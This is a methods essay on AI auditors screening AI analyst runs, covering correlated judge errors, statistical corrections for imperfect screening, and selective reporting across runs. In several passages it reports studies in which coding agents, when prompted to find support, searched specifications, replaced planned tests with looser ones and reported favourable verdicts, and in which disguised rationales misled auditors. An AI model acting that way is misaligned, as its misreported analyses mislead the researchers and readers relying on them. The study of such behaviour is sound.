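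The simplest remedy for self-preference is to use an auditor from a different developer than the analyst, as Vaccaro and colleagues did in AutoAnalysis. If a study uses both Claude and Qwen analysts, the auditor should come from a third company so that it never audits a model from its own family.

If the aim is to remove invalid runs, how well an auditor detects them matters more than whether it is the same model as the analyst. Suppose auditor A catches 85% of other models' invalid runs but only 75% of its own, while an auditor that produced none of the runs catches 65% of all invalid ones. If their false rejection rates are similar, A is the better choice even for its own runs. If the aim is to compare analyst models, however, A's lower catch rate on its own runs would distort the result, and the team should measure that difference or use a different auditor.

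A panel limits the influence of any one auditor's self-preference, since under majority voting that auditor decides the outcome only when the others split. It does less about shared errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, judge whether one sentence follows from another. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

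*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*),

where *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, *n* is about 2.2. However many similar judges join the panel, *n* can't exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

On the first dataset, the panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. On a second dataset, Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone scored 84.2% and the panel 77.7%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items in the first dataset, where fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Kohli chose items on which people often disagree, so some of these errors may be defensible readings. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar loss for ten other judges, which were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. Differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not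 remove the shared errors.

Three auditors whose misses were independent would screen as well as the three independent readings in the earlier example, where a majority vote missed 10% of invalid runs and a rule that rejects on any objection missed 1%. If each auditor still misses 20% of invalid runs, but half of those misses come from a fault that none of the three can recognise, the majority vote misses 13% and the rule that rejects on any objection misses 10%. The auditors' errors then have a correlation of 0.44, close to what Kohli measured. A panel's split verdicts are still worth sending to a person, as with repeated readings by one auditor.

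Code-based checks avoid both problems when a fault has a clear test. A rerun gives the same number whichever model wrote the script, and randomly shuffling the skin tones in a dataset of soccer players exposes standard errors that are too small, even if every auditor accepts them. A model or a person still has to decide questions of judgement.

A model that writes a check can build into it the same error it overlooks in analyses. For instance, it might shuffle the soccer data row by row, which ignores clustering. Before relying on such a check, the team should run it on a script with a known clustering error and confirm that the script fails.

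## What imperfect screening does to the pooled result

Any auditor will pass some invalid runs and reject some valid ones. The effect on the pooled result depends on how many mistakes the auditor makes and on which runs, so an auditor with fairly low error rates can still bias the result.

### How many invalid runs pass

If 300 of 1,000 pooled runs are invalid, an auditor with a detection rate of 80% and a false rejection rate of 10% rejects 240 invalid runs and 70 valid ones. Of the 690 runs that remain, 60 (8.7%) are invalid.

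For any pool, with *q*, *D* and *F* again standing for the invalid share, the detection rate and the false rejection rate, the invalid share among the runs that pass is

*q*(1 − *D*) / [*q*(1 − *D*) + (1 − *q*)(1 − *F*)].

The numerator counts the invalid runs that pass, and the denominator counts all runs that pass. With the same auditor, the result depends heavily on the starting share:

| Invalid before screening | 5% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
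|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid among passed runs | 1.2% | 2.4% | 8.7% | 18.2% | 34.1% | 66.7% |

Screening multiplies the ratio of invalid to valid runs by (1 − *D*)/(1 − *F*), which is 0.22 here. A pool with few invalid runs has almost none left after screening, but a pool that starts out 90% invalid is still mostly invalid. A run that passes is therefore less likely to be valid if it came from a careless analyst than if it came from a careful one.

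Raising the detection rate from 80% to 90% would nearly halve the invalid share in the example, to 4.5%. Eliminating false rejections instead would lower it only to 7.9%. A team that cares only about invalid runs will therefore want a strict auditor, but strictness has a drawback that this formula doesn't show.

### Rejections that depend on the result

Suppose that 350 of the 700 valid runs support the hypothesis and 350 don't, and that the auditor rejects 5% of the supporting runs and 15% of the others. On average, 332.5 supporting runs and 297.5 others pass. The overall false rejection rate is still 10%, but support among the valid runs that pass has risen from 50% to 52.8%.

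Screening leaves the distribution of valid results unbiased if a valid run's chance of passing doesn't depend on its result. Let π(*t*) be the chance that a valid run with result *t* passes. If π varies with *t*, screening shifts the average result among valid runs by Cov(*t*, π)/E(π), the covariance between result and chance of passing divided by the average chance. In the example, this is 0.025/0.9, or 2.8 percentage points. An auditor that rejected 40% of valid runs at random would waste a lot of work but introduce no bias.

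Launching more runs doesn't help. With 630 valid runs left, the standard error of the support rate is 2 points, so 52.8% is easily compatible with an even split. With a pool five times as large, the same 52.8% would be three standard errors above 50% and would look like a real finding.

Hiding the estimates from the auditor doesn't guarantee equal treatment either, because the result often depends on the method. In Gao and Xiao's experiment with 150 agents, the median estimate was a 6.1% annual rise in trading volume among agents that measured it in dollars and a 4.6% annual fall among those that measured it in shares. Sixty agents used shares. If the other 90 all used dollars, an auditor that rejected more than a third of the dollar runs and none of the share runs would change the overall median from a rise to a fall.

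Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, had AI agents fit thousands of models to survey data to test whether immigration affects support for the welfare state. Given only descriptions of the analytic choices behind one positive estimate and one negative estimate, a classifier would correctly identify which was which about 92% of the time. An auditor reads much the same description, so an auditor that favors certain methods can end up favoring certain results.

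The invalid runs that pass also affect the pooled result. Suppose 200 of the 300 invalid runs support the hypothesis, and the auditor misses 20% of invalid runs regardless of their result.

| | Before screening | After screening |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, supports | 350 | 332.5 |
| Valid, doesn't support | 350 | 297.5 |
| Invalid, supports | 200 | 40 |
| Invalid, doesn't support | 100 | 20 |
| All runs | 1,000 | 690 |
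| Share supporting | 55.0% | 54.0% |

The correct figure is 50%, the support rate among all valid runs. Screening hardly changes the pooled rate, because removing invalid runs lowers it and the uneven rejection of valid runs raises it again. A team that compared results with and without screening might therefore conclude that the auditor was neutral. In Bertran and colleagues' study, support rates also hardly changed for the personas that weren't seeking confirmation, and two canceling errors could produce the same pattern.

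Overall rejection rates can even be misleading about the direction of an auditor's bias. Among valid runs, this auditor is three times as likely to reject the ones that don't support the hypothesis, even though it rejects a larger share of supporting runs overall (32%, compared with 29% of the others).

The direct test is to have experts identify valid runs, then compare how often the auditor rejects those with different kinds of results. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rejection rates of 5% and 15%, the team would need about 140 valid runs of each kind. Miao and colleagues found no significant difference in pass rates between agents with opposing beliefs on any of four questions. That is mildly encouraging, but with only 20 runs per belief on each question, the comparison could easily have missed a gap of 15 points.

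### Estimating the true invalid share

A team that knows its auditor's error rates can work backwards from the rejection rate. The rejection rate is *r* = *qD* + (1 − *q*)*F*, and solving for *q* gives

*q* = (*r* − *F*)/(*D* − *F*).

This is the Rogan-Gladen formula, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to models that act as judges. In the example, the auditor rejects 31% of the runs, so the formula gives *q* = (0.31 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 30%, which is the correct value.

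The raw rejection rate was already close to 30% because the 60 missed runs and the 70 wrongly rejected ones nearly cancel out. If only 5% of runs were invalid, the same auditor would reject 13.5% of all runs, almost three times the true share.

Bertran and colleagues' screen excluded 33% of runs. If their auditor had the error rates in the example, about 33% of the runs were invalid. If it had the rates that Luo and colleagues measured for an older auditor with logs and code (78% detection and 30% false rejection), only about 7% were invalid. Neither figure is a real estimate, because some runs were excluded for missing outputs, but the gap between them shows that the share of invalid runs can't be inferred from the exclusion rate alone.

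The formula assumes that the auditor's error rates are the same in the pool as in the runs used to measure them. Suppose a team measures a detection rate of 80% on planted faults, but the auditor catches only 60% of the faults that occur naturally in analysts' work. It then rejects 25% of the runs, and the formula gives an invalid share of 21% when the true share is 30%.

Dividing by *D* − *F* also magnifies any error in the other numbers. If that difference is 0.1, a one-point error in the rejection rate becomes a ten-point error in the result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends reporting *D* − *F*, also known as Youden's J, before relying on any corrected figure.

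Poor auditors and small samples can make the correction useless:

- *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that catches roughly 20% of faults. If such a judge flags 10% of cases, the true share could be anywhere from 29% to 56%, depending on the assumed error rates. If it flags nothing, no formula can recover the true share.
- In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one of the two error rates for a film dataset rested on three labelled items. Three of the four corrected shares for that dataset came out below zero.

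A negative share usually means the rejection rate is lower than the assumed false rejection rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such values to zero. It measures its classifier's error rates on 164 labelled pairs and applies them to 65,704 pairs. Its confidence intervals include the uncertainty in those error rates, whereas many applications treat the measured rates as exact.

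### Adding a random sample of expert labels

With prediction-powered inference, the auditor judges every run, experts judge a random sample of the runs, and the team uses that sample to estimate how far off the auditor's total is.

Suppose experts label 200 of the 1,000 runs and find 60 invalid, while the auditor rejected 62 of the same 200. In this sample, the auditor's rejection rate is one percentage point higher than the invalid share. The auditor rejected 31% of the other 800 runs, so subtracting one point gives a corrected invalid share of 30%. This correction doesn't require calculating the auditor's detection rate or false rejection rate.

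The same method can correct the pooled result. In the example, 37.25% of all runs pass and support the hypothesis, but only 35% are valid and support it. A random sample would show this 2.25-point excess, give or take sampling error. It would also show that 70% of runs are valid, although 69% pass. Dividing 35% by 70% gives the correct support rate of 50%. The uneven rejections don't bias this calculation, because the sample includes wrongly rejected runs, both supporting and non-supporting, in about the right proportions.

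The correction works only if experts label a random sample of runs. If they read only the runs that passed, they never see the wrongly rejected ones. If they read the runs they find suspicious, the auditor will look worse than it is. The team also can't use runs it looked at when adjusting the auditor's prompt, since the auditor would do unusually well on them.

The correction also treats the experts' labels as correct. Miao and colleagues had three reviewers with PhD-level statistical training judge each of 40 AI analyses, and agreement between them was only 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The correction therefore estimates what a majority of the experts would have decided, which may be the best available standard but is not very reliable.

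Prediction-powered inference needs labels from the pool it corrects, whereas the Rogan-Gladen formula can reuse error rates from an earlier pool. Suppose the labels come from a pool with 30% invalid runs, and the next pool has 60%. The auditor rejects 52% of the new runs. Subtracting the old one-point correction gives 51%, which is nine points too low, but the Rogan-Gladen formula gives (0.52 − 0.10)/0.70, or 60%. Lee and colleagues prefer the formula for this reason. It is accurate only if the auditor's error rates are the same in both pools, which is doubtful if the new runs have different faults.

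### How many labels are enough

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives variance formulas for both corrections. The table applies them to the example's invalid share of 30%. Each cell is the 95% margin of error, in percentage points, when experts label a random sample of the 1,000 runs and the auditor alone judges the rest.

| Labelled runs | Experts' labels alone | Rogan-Gladen | Prediction-powered | Prediction-powered, tuned |
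|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±12.7 | ±13.8 | ±10.4 | ±9.4 |
| 100 | ±9.0 | ±10.3 | ±7.7 | ±6.8 |
| 200 | ±6.4 | ±8.0 | ±5.9 | ±5.0 |

The tuned version gives the auditor's verdicts less weight when they are less reliable. Here, with 200 labels, the weight is about 0.55. Quadrupling the number of labels roughly halves the margin for every method except Rogan-Gladen, whose margin shrinks more slowly.

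The Rogan-Gladen formula does worse here than ignoring the auditor and using only the experts' labels. Lee and colleagues derived the conditions under which this happens and found that none of the seven judges they tested on one popular benchmark of chatbot answers beat human labels alone. The formula makes most sense for a team that already has good estimates of the auditor's error rates and can't label the new pool.

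Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a simple way to work out what the auditor's verdicts are worth. If experts label *m* of *N* runs and *ρ* is the correlation between their labels and the auditor's verdicts, the combined data are worth

*m* / (1 − *ρ*²(1 − *m*/*N*))

labels. In the example, *ρ*² is 0.48, so 200 labels plus the auditor's verdicts are worth about 325 labels. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels for each group in a comparison, and a *ρ*² of at least 0.4. Below about 0.2, the verdicts add almost nothing.

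The correction is still necessary when a judge meets the threshold, because a judge that slightly but consistently favors one side agrees well with people yet produces a precise but wrong answer. In simulations with yes-or-no verdicts, Arawjo found that a judge with a kappa of 0.81, which most researchers would consider excellent, could produce false positives about 37% of the time when its errors leaned one way. For ratings on a scale, the risk was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90.

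Estimating the support rate among valid runs takes more labels than estimating the invalid share. With 200 labels, the corrected support rate in the example has a margin of about ±5.4 points, compared with ±8.3 from the experts' labels alone. The screened rate was off by 4 points, which is within that smaller margin. Correcting with 200 labels would therefore remove the bias on average, but 200 labels are probably too few to detect it.

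*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected its automatic scores using 48 labelled items in each of two groups. The correction reduced the difference between the groups from 11.3 points to 3.2, while a separate rating of the same material gave a difference of 7.0. The interval around the corrected difference included zero, so the paper did not use it as a headline result.

### One correction for each group

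Comparing groups of runs requires separate error rates for each group. Suppose 20% of the runs from each of two analyst models are invalid. The auditor has the usual error rates for model B and rejects 24% of its runs. It is more lenient with model A, rejecting half of the invalid runs and 5% of the valid ones, or 14% of all A's runs. If the team applies B's error rates to both models, the formula gives the correct invalid share of 20% for B but only 6% for A.

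Fiedler found such a failure in real data. Two models answered biology exam questions, and a third judged the answers. The difference between the judge's detection rate and its false-alarm rate was 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for the other's. Using one set of error rates for both models could make the better one look clearly worse.

An auditor's detection rate can also differ between datasets. It might catch most invalid runs on the soccer data but miss many on the election surveys, which involve harder analysis choices. A single overall detection rate would then be wrong for both.

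### The spread among accepted runs

Bertran and colleagues' analysts still disagreed after screening. On the television-news question, the accepted estimates still ranged from negative to positive, so some had the sign the hypothesis predicted and others had the opposite sign. The analysts whose work was accepted differed in how many covariates they used, which regression they fitted, how they calculated standard errors and how they combined election years.

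This spread comes from differences in the analysts' choices, not from sampling error. Sampling error arises because a survey happens to reach some people and not others, so a new survey would give a somewhat different answer. Here every analyst had the same file with the same respondents, so two analysts who made identical choices would get identical estimates, unless their methods used random numbers.

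Choosing different election years is a partial exception, because analysts who choose different years study different respondents. Their estimates would differ a little by chance even if television news had the same association in every year. But that chance difference enters the results only because the analysts chose different years.

Averaging more runs doesn't reduce the sampling error they share. If 1,000 estimates have a standard deviation of 0.03, their average has a standard error of about 0.001. This standard error measures how precisely the team knows the average result its AI analysts would report for this file, not how close that average is to the true population value.

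The spread of estimates between runs can easily exceed the statistical uncertainty within a single run. On the immigration question, 4,392 of Miao and colleagues' specifications passed an AI review, and 71% of those gave negative estimates. The middle 95% of estimates spanned a range about 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval for a single analysis. In Gao and Xiao's experiment, the middle half of estimates spanned more than three times the typical standard error for four of the six hypotheses, but less than the standard error for one.

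Some of the remaining spread may come from invalid runs that passed, and these can account for most of the extreme estimates. Suppose the 630 valid runs in the example have normally distributed estimates with a standard deviation of 1, and the 60 invalid ones have a standard deviation of 3 around the same average. About 21 runs would then lie more than 3 away from the average, and 19 of them would be invalid. The full range is therefore a poor summary of a screened pool, and the middle 90% of estimates would be safer.

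On the television-news question, an analyst who codes the mismatch score backwards gets an estimate with the wrong sign, and the coded sign check won't catch the error if the written conclusion matches the estimate. Such errors are unlikely to explain the whole spread, since the analysts differed in many choices, but someone should inspect the runs with unusual signs.

### When a narrower spread is misleading

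An auditor can make the accepted estimates agree more closely by rejecting valid runs, so closer agreement does not show that it screens well. If 400 valid runs use one defensible measure and 300 use another, rejecting all 300 makes the remaining estimates agree closely but removes the evidence that the answer depends on the measure.

When Gao and Xiao repeated the trading-volume task with 35 agents based on OpenAI's models, the interquartile range of the estimates fell from 10.7 percentage points to 1.7. The range narrowed because 34 of the agents chose to measure volume in shares, not because they had resolved how it should be measured. The only agent that chose dollars estimated growth of 5.8% a year, close to what the earlier dollar-based agents had found, so the disagreement between the two measures remained, though this group hardly sampled it.

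AI analysts can also agree because none of them tries a method that people use. All 150 of the original agents estimated trends with ordinary least-squares regression. None used relative changes, although 58% of the human teams in the study that inspired the experiment did. The wording of the agents' instructions may have steered them towards regression.

A good auditor can also widen the spread of estimates by removing soccer runs that reproduce the published result from memory, since the estimates from those runs are close together. To test whether screening improves accuracy, a team needs data with a known answer. It could add an effect of known size to shuffled data, run the analysts and the auditor as usual, and check whether the accepted estimates are closer to that effect than the rejected ones.

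### What to report

Readers need enough information to undo the screening or repeat it under a different rule. A report on the 1,000-run example, in which experts labeled 200 randomly chosen runs, might include the following.

| Item | In the example |
|---|---|
| Support among all runs | 55% of 1,000 |
| Support among accepted runs | 54% of 690 |
| Corrected support among valid runs | 50%, give or take 5.4 points |
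| Detection rate | 80%, from 60 invalid runs (95% interval 68% to 88%) |
| False rejection rate | 10%, from 140 valid runs (6% to 16%) |
| False rejections by result | 5% of supporting and 15% of other valid runs, from about 70 of each |

The report should also show the spread of estimates before and after screening, since a support rate doesn't show it. If the auditor uses several verdicts, the team should show the result for each possible cut-off. In Bertran and colleagues' study, that would mean one result for "Compliant" runs alone and another for "Compliant" and "Minor issues" runs together.

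The audit should record whether each run was rejected for fabricated results, wrong variables, unsuitable methods or missing outputs. A pool that lost 300 runs because software crashed is very different from one that lost 300 because of an auditor's judgment about survey weights.

Bertran and colleagues give exclusion rates for every model and persona, and they plot p-values both for all runs and for accepted runs only. But without the auditor's error rates, readers can't apply either correction to the published results.

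Arawjo's checklist for studies with model judges adds the judge's exact version, prompt and settings, how the researchers chose the items to label, who the human raters were and how well they agreed with one another. A public table with one row per run would be most useful, listing the estimate, its interval, the verdict and the reason for any rejection. With that table and the transcripts, another group could label its own random sample and calculate the corrections the original team left out.

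## Why screening single runs does not stop selective reporting

The corrections for an imperfect auditor all start from a complete pool of runs. A user who orders a hundred runs and shows readers only one of them leaves nothing to correct. Even an auditor that never made a mistake wouldn't prevent this, for the following reasons:

1. On many questions, several valid specifications lead to different answers from the same data.
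2. The auditor judges one run at a time and has no information about the others.
3. A user can order many runs and report only one.
4. The reported run can therefore be valid, and pass, while the report misleads readers about what the data show.

Premise 1 is an empirical claim, and it is false for some questions. When Bertran and colleagues gave their analysts one human team's documented soccer specification, the choices it left open did not change the conclusion, so a user would have gained little by picking among those runs. For the television news question, however, some accepted estimates were positive and others were negative.

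In Premise 2, the auditor receives one transcript and one report. A team could give it more, as some of the remedies below do.

Premise 3 was rarely true of human analysts. A researcher could not easily have hired all 29 analyst teams in the soccer study and hidden 28 of their answers. An AI run took at most an hour in Bertran and colleagues' system, and a researcher can keep such a run secret.

### One supporting run out of ten

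If 20% of the valid runs on a question support a claim, the chance that at least one of *k* independent valid runs supports it is 1 − 0.8ᵏ. That chance is 67% for five runs, 89% for ten and over 95% for 14.

A supporting run is weaker evidence if someone picked it from several. Suppose that 60% of valid runs support a claim when it is true and 20% do when it is false, and that a reader initially gives the claim a 50% chance of being true. If only one run was done and it supports the claim, the reader's confidence should rise to 75%. If someone picked the supporting run from ten, it should rise only to 53%, because ten runs on a false claim will usually include at least one that supports it. The report and transcript of the supporting run could be word-for-word the same in both cases, so an auditor that reads only those can't distinguish them.

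Picking the most favourable run also exaggerates the size of an effect. If the estimates from valid runs are normally distributed, the largest of ten is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of a hundred about 2.5.

*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* argues that agents speed up the production of claims backed by selectively chosen analyses, and that a significant result on a single dataset does not verify a claim.

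An auditor can catch a search within a single run more easily than one spread across several, because the transcript records each attempt. If an analyst fits 20 models in one run and reports the best, the auditor can count the other 19. If the user instead orders 20 runs that fit one model each and reports the best, the result is equally misleading, but no single transcript shows that a search took place.

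### Retrying a rejected run

The same arithmetic applies to a user who wants to report an invalid analysis. If the auditor catches 80% of invalid runs, each attempt has a 20% chance of passing, and ten independent attempts again give an 89% chance that at least one passes. To keep that chance below 5%, the auditor would have to catch about 99.5% of invalid runs.

If the auditor decides by majority vote over three independent readings of each run, at least one of ten attempts still passes 67% of the time. Rejecting a run if any of the three readings rejects it lowers this to 8%, but also rejects many more valid runs.

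These figures assume that the auditor misses faults at random. If it always catches a particular fault, resubmitting a transcript with that fault will never get it past the auditor. But the user can order a new run with a different fault, or read the auditor's comments and remove whatever revealed the fault. Withholding the comments would make it harder for honest users to see what to fix.

Rerunning an analysis becomes a problem when the user stops at the first run with a welcome answer and doesn't mention the earlier ones. Rerunning is necessary after a software crash, and launching extra runs to reach a target number of valid ones, like the target Bertran and colleagues set, is harmless if the team reports every run that passes.

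### When runs are not independent

Repeated runs with the same model, prompt and data are independent and equally likely to support the hypothesis, provided that the agents can't read one another's work. The 89% figure is then correct if 20% is the support rate for that combination of model, prompt and data.

The estimated chance that at least one of ten runs supports the claim is too high if 20% is an average over different questions. Suppose that 40% of valid runs support the claim on half of all questions, and none do on the other half. The average is still 20%, but the chance that at least one of ten runs supports the claim is 99% for the first half and zero for the second, or about 50% overall. If every run on a given question reaches the same answer, the chance stays at 20% however many runs are ordered.

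A user whose runs are too similar can switch to another agent. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, each test 20 times whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. They measured the overlap between pairs of statistical models as the share of analytic decisions in either model that appeared in both. The median overlap was 0.70 for two Codex models, 0.45 for two Claude Code models and 0.55 for one of each. Someone using Codex would therefore get more variety by adding Claude Code, whose models differed from one another about as much as those of human teams did.

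Dependence between attempts can also help the user. Suppose two of ten valid specifications support the claim, and an agent reads its earlier results and never repeats a specification. Five attempts have a 78% chance of finding support at least once, compared with 67% for independent attempts, and nine attempts are certain to find it.

### What the personas changed

Bertran and colleagues' persona experiment shows how much an instruction to search can change conclusions, and how much of that change an auditor removes. The table gives the share of runs the auditor excluded under each persona, and the lowest and highest exclusion rates among the four analyst models.

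| Persona | Excluded | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Negative (doubts the hypothesis) | 21% | 8–31% |
| Standard (neutral) | 23% | 5–29% |
| Positive (believes the hypothesis) | 22% | 3–31% |
| Confirmation-seeking | 53% | 33–82% |
| Strong confirmation-seeking | 57% | 32–84% |

Among the runs that passed, the share supporting the hypothesis still differed greatly between the negative persona and the strong confirmation-seeking one. The gap was 34 percentage points on the election surveys and 66 on the METR trial. (Bertran and colleagues also put the largest swing at 47 points when they average over models, so its size depends on how one averages.)

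Screening narrowed the gap, mainly by lowering support under the two confirmation-seeking prompts. On the soccer and METR data, the confirmation-seeking personas also produced lower p-values than the others, and screening reduced this difference but did not eliminate it. On the election surveys, p-values varied widely under every persona.

The auditor most often criticized rejected runs for searching through specifications, overclaiming in the conclusion and estimating the wrong quantity. The first two were far more common under the confirmation-seeking prompts. Rejected runs under those prompts also more often restricted the sample in ways that changed the effect.

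Bertran and colleagues do not list which favourable choices passed under each persona, but they do show where accepted runs still differed, and not only on the election surveys:

- On the METR data, accepted runs handled recorded times of zero differently, adjusted for different covariates and modelled the programmers' repeated tasks in different ways.
- On the soccer data, they used either linear or logistic models, and they differed in how they clustered standard errors and treated rare events.

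Most of these choices are defensible, so an auditor would be right to accept them even when an analyst made them for a bad reason. Clustering may be an exception. If some accepted soccer runs ignored the repeated rows for each player, the auditor missed a defect.

The confirmation-seeking prompt also makes detection harder because it requires the analyst to give, for every choice, a rationale "that would be acceptable to a critical reader". The analyst can present the deletion of an inconvenient outlier as routine quality control, leaving the auditor to infer the real reason from the rest of the transcript.

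Excluding 57% of runs mostly increases the number of attempts a user needs, so it is a weaker defence than it sounds. With a 43% pass rate, a user needs 2.3 attempts on average to get one accepted run, one more than the 1.3 needed under the standard persona.

### A stated belief and an order to find support

In Bertran and colleagues' study, an analyst's attitude mattered much less than an instruction to search. On the soccer and METR data, p-values under the negative and positive personas were almost indistinguishable from those under the standard one. Alizadeh and colleagues found something similar with the newer models Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

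The agents worked on the immigration question that Breznau and colleagues had given to 73 human teams. In each run, the agent wrote a plan, a script, a table of estimates and a conclusion. Twenty further runs of each agent began with a statement that the agent was a social scientist who believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and therefore favoured tougher immigration laws.

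The belief changed the agents' methods but barely changed their results. Claude Code included more countries, and Codex added more controls for fixed differences between countries and years. The average estimate went from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for both agents. Claude Code concluded that the hypothesis was supported in 5 of 20 runs instead of 2, and Codex in 4 instead of 3. Chance could easily produce these differences. Human teams with anti-immigration views had averaged −0.013, compared with −0.001 for neutral teams.

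The evidence that the methods changed is weaker than the evidence that the results stayed stable. No single decision shifted by a statistically detectable amount, and with 193 decisions and 20 runs per group, some large shifts will appear by chance.

Another version of the prompt instructed the agents to try other defensible approaches and select the results that best matched the hypothesis. Now the verdicts came apart from the estimates:

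| | Claude Code, default | Claude Code, told to select | Codex, default | Codex, told to select |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates significantly in the hypothesised direction | 18.7% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 24.7% |
| Runs concluding "supported" | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change in verdicts mainly to plans that lacked an explicit rule for turning a set of estimates into a verdict. One of Claude Code's plans, for example, had a rule to declare support if at least four of six coefficients were negative with p < 0.05. Under the default prompt, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans contained an explicit rule (12 by another count in the paper), and under the selection prompt only 8 did.

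That explanation seems incomplete, because three fewer rules can't account for 16 more verdicts of "supported". The paper's counts imply that none of the 11 default runs with a rule ended in a verdict of "supported", while at least six of the eight such runs under the selection prompt did. Having a rule in the plan therefore gave little protection. The drop in conclusions that quoted a rule from the plan, from ten to two, is more telling. In one run, Claude Code replaced the test that its main specification required with a looser count of coefficients.

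An auditor that screens single runs could catch much of this by comparing the plan with the conclusion, and code that applied the planned rule would catch it more reliably. But Codex wrote no explicit rules in its default plans, so a team would have to supply the rule.

### Requests that agents refuse

*Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (Asher et al., 2026) tested whether pressure for significance changes the estimates themselves. In the experiment, as described in *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026), two coding agents analysed data from four published political science studies that had found little or no effect. The researchers varied how they described the research and applied four levels of pressure.

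The agents' estimates stayed stable under ordinary prompts. When asked outright for significant results, the agents refused and called the request scientific misconduct. But they searched systematically through specifications when a prompt presented this as a way of reporting uncertainty. The estimates became more inflated where the research design left more room for choice.

Bertran and colleagues' confirmation-seeking prompt is similarly disguised as a stress test that shows how strongly the data can support the hypothesis. Exploring the range of possible results is legitimate, as in a multiverse analysis. The misuse comes afterwards, when someone reports the favourable end of the range as the finding.

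Refusals do not prevent users from selecting among runs, because no agent receives an improper request. Each agent gets a neutral prompt and does an honest analysis, and the user then chooses which runs to report.

Balani and Panda's own experiment gave a language model no choice of specification. In each of 480 runs, the model received a fixed summary of results and one of four instructions. One instruction was to make the strongest possible case that the findings were meaningful. This instruction never changed the model's factual conclusion on data with no effect, or with an apparent effect that a confounder explained. But when the study was too small to settle the question, all 30 responses were wrong, mostly because they confidently reported "no effect".

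Pressure in the opposite direction did more damage to true findings. When the prompt asked for brutal criticism, 29 of 30 responses reached a wrong conclusion about a real effect. Auditor prompts may carry the same risk, since Bertran and colleagues' auditor plays a harsh "reviewer #2".

Another language model assigned those labels, and they are rough. The "tone-only" label was supposed to mean that the conclusion remained correct, but in the two worst conditions nearly every response got both that label and the label for a wrong conclusion.

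### Why the findings differ

The studies agree more than their headlines suggest, since both found that a stated belief had little effect. When an agent was told to find support, Bertran and colleagues saw p-values fall, whereas Alizadeh and colleagues mainly saw the verdicts change.

Part of the difference probably comes from what each team counted. Bertran and colleagues took one main estimate from each run, so an analyst that picked a favourable specification changed that run's data point. Alizadeh and colleagues pooled every estimate in a run's table, and Claude Code's default runs had about 53 each. If an agent fits 53 models and bases its conclusion on the ten that support the hypothesis, the distribution of all 53 estimates stays the same. The distribution can therefore remain stable despite heavy selection, and the change in verdicts may reflect that selection, since it could not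 appear in the pooled estimates.

The prompts also differed greatly. Alizadeh and colleagues added a short instruction, while Bertran and colleagues supplied a long set of instructions that covered subgroups, transformations, exclusions and one-sided tests, and ruled out any correction for the number of attempts.

An instruction that changed Claude Code's verdict in most runs had almost no effect on Codex, so a result for one agent is weak evidence about another. Bertran and colleagues used older models than either.

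How much choice the data leave the analyst explains less of the gap in support than one might expect. Asher and colleagues' finding implies that a randomised trial should leave little to exploit, but Bertran and colleagues found their largest gap in the METR trial and their smallest in the election surveys, which require many more decisions. The METR gap may be large because the typical result is close to the threshold, where a yes-or-no verdict exaggerates small changes.

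### Changing what the user has to report

Since the problem lies in the set of runs, the remedies have to apply to the set. Return to the question on which 20% of valid runs support the claim, and suppose the user orders ten independent runs. The chance of a supportive report depends on the reporting rule:

| Reporting rule | Chance that the report supports the claim |
|---|---|
| Report any one run, chosen after the results are known | 89% |
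| Report one run, chosen by number beforehand | 20% |
| Report "supported" only if at least six of the ten runs support the claim | 0.6% |

The user has to commit in advance to both the number of runs and a way of combining or choosing them. Fixing only the number isn't enough, because the first rule also fixes it at ten. The commitment should also cover the analyst models, the prompts, the auditor and what happens to rejected runs.

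A user can defeat even the strictest of these rules by repeating the whole batch. The blog post *editorial screening when science is cheap* summarises a paper that estimates AI agents have cut the cost of searching through specifications in economics about 170-fold. Someone who could once afford one batch of ten runs could now afford about 170 batches, and the chance that at least one had six supporting runs would be about 67%. The paper proposes that journals require a certain number of significant results from a set of checks that grows with researchers' capacity to test. This makes sense in principle, but a journal would need a good estimate of that capacity, which keeps changing.

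When research uses language models to generate or label data, a researcher can adjust the prompt or output format until the desired result appears. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligoric and Shah (2026) propose that researchers register the study for a model that hasn't been released yet. Nobody can try out a prompt on that model beforehand, so the result can't have guided the plan.

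The same idea could work for AI analysts. A team would publish its prompts and decision rule, but would have to wait for the next model release to run them. The protection would be weaker if the new model analysed data much as the old one did, because a prompt that reliably produced support on the old model would probably do so again.

### Logs and held-out data

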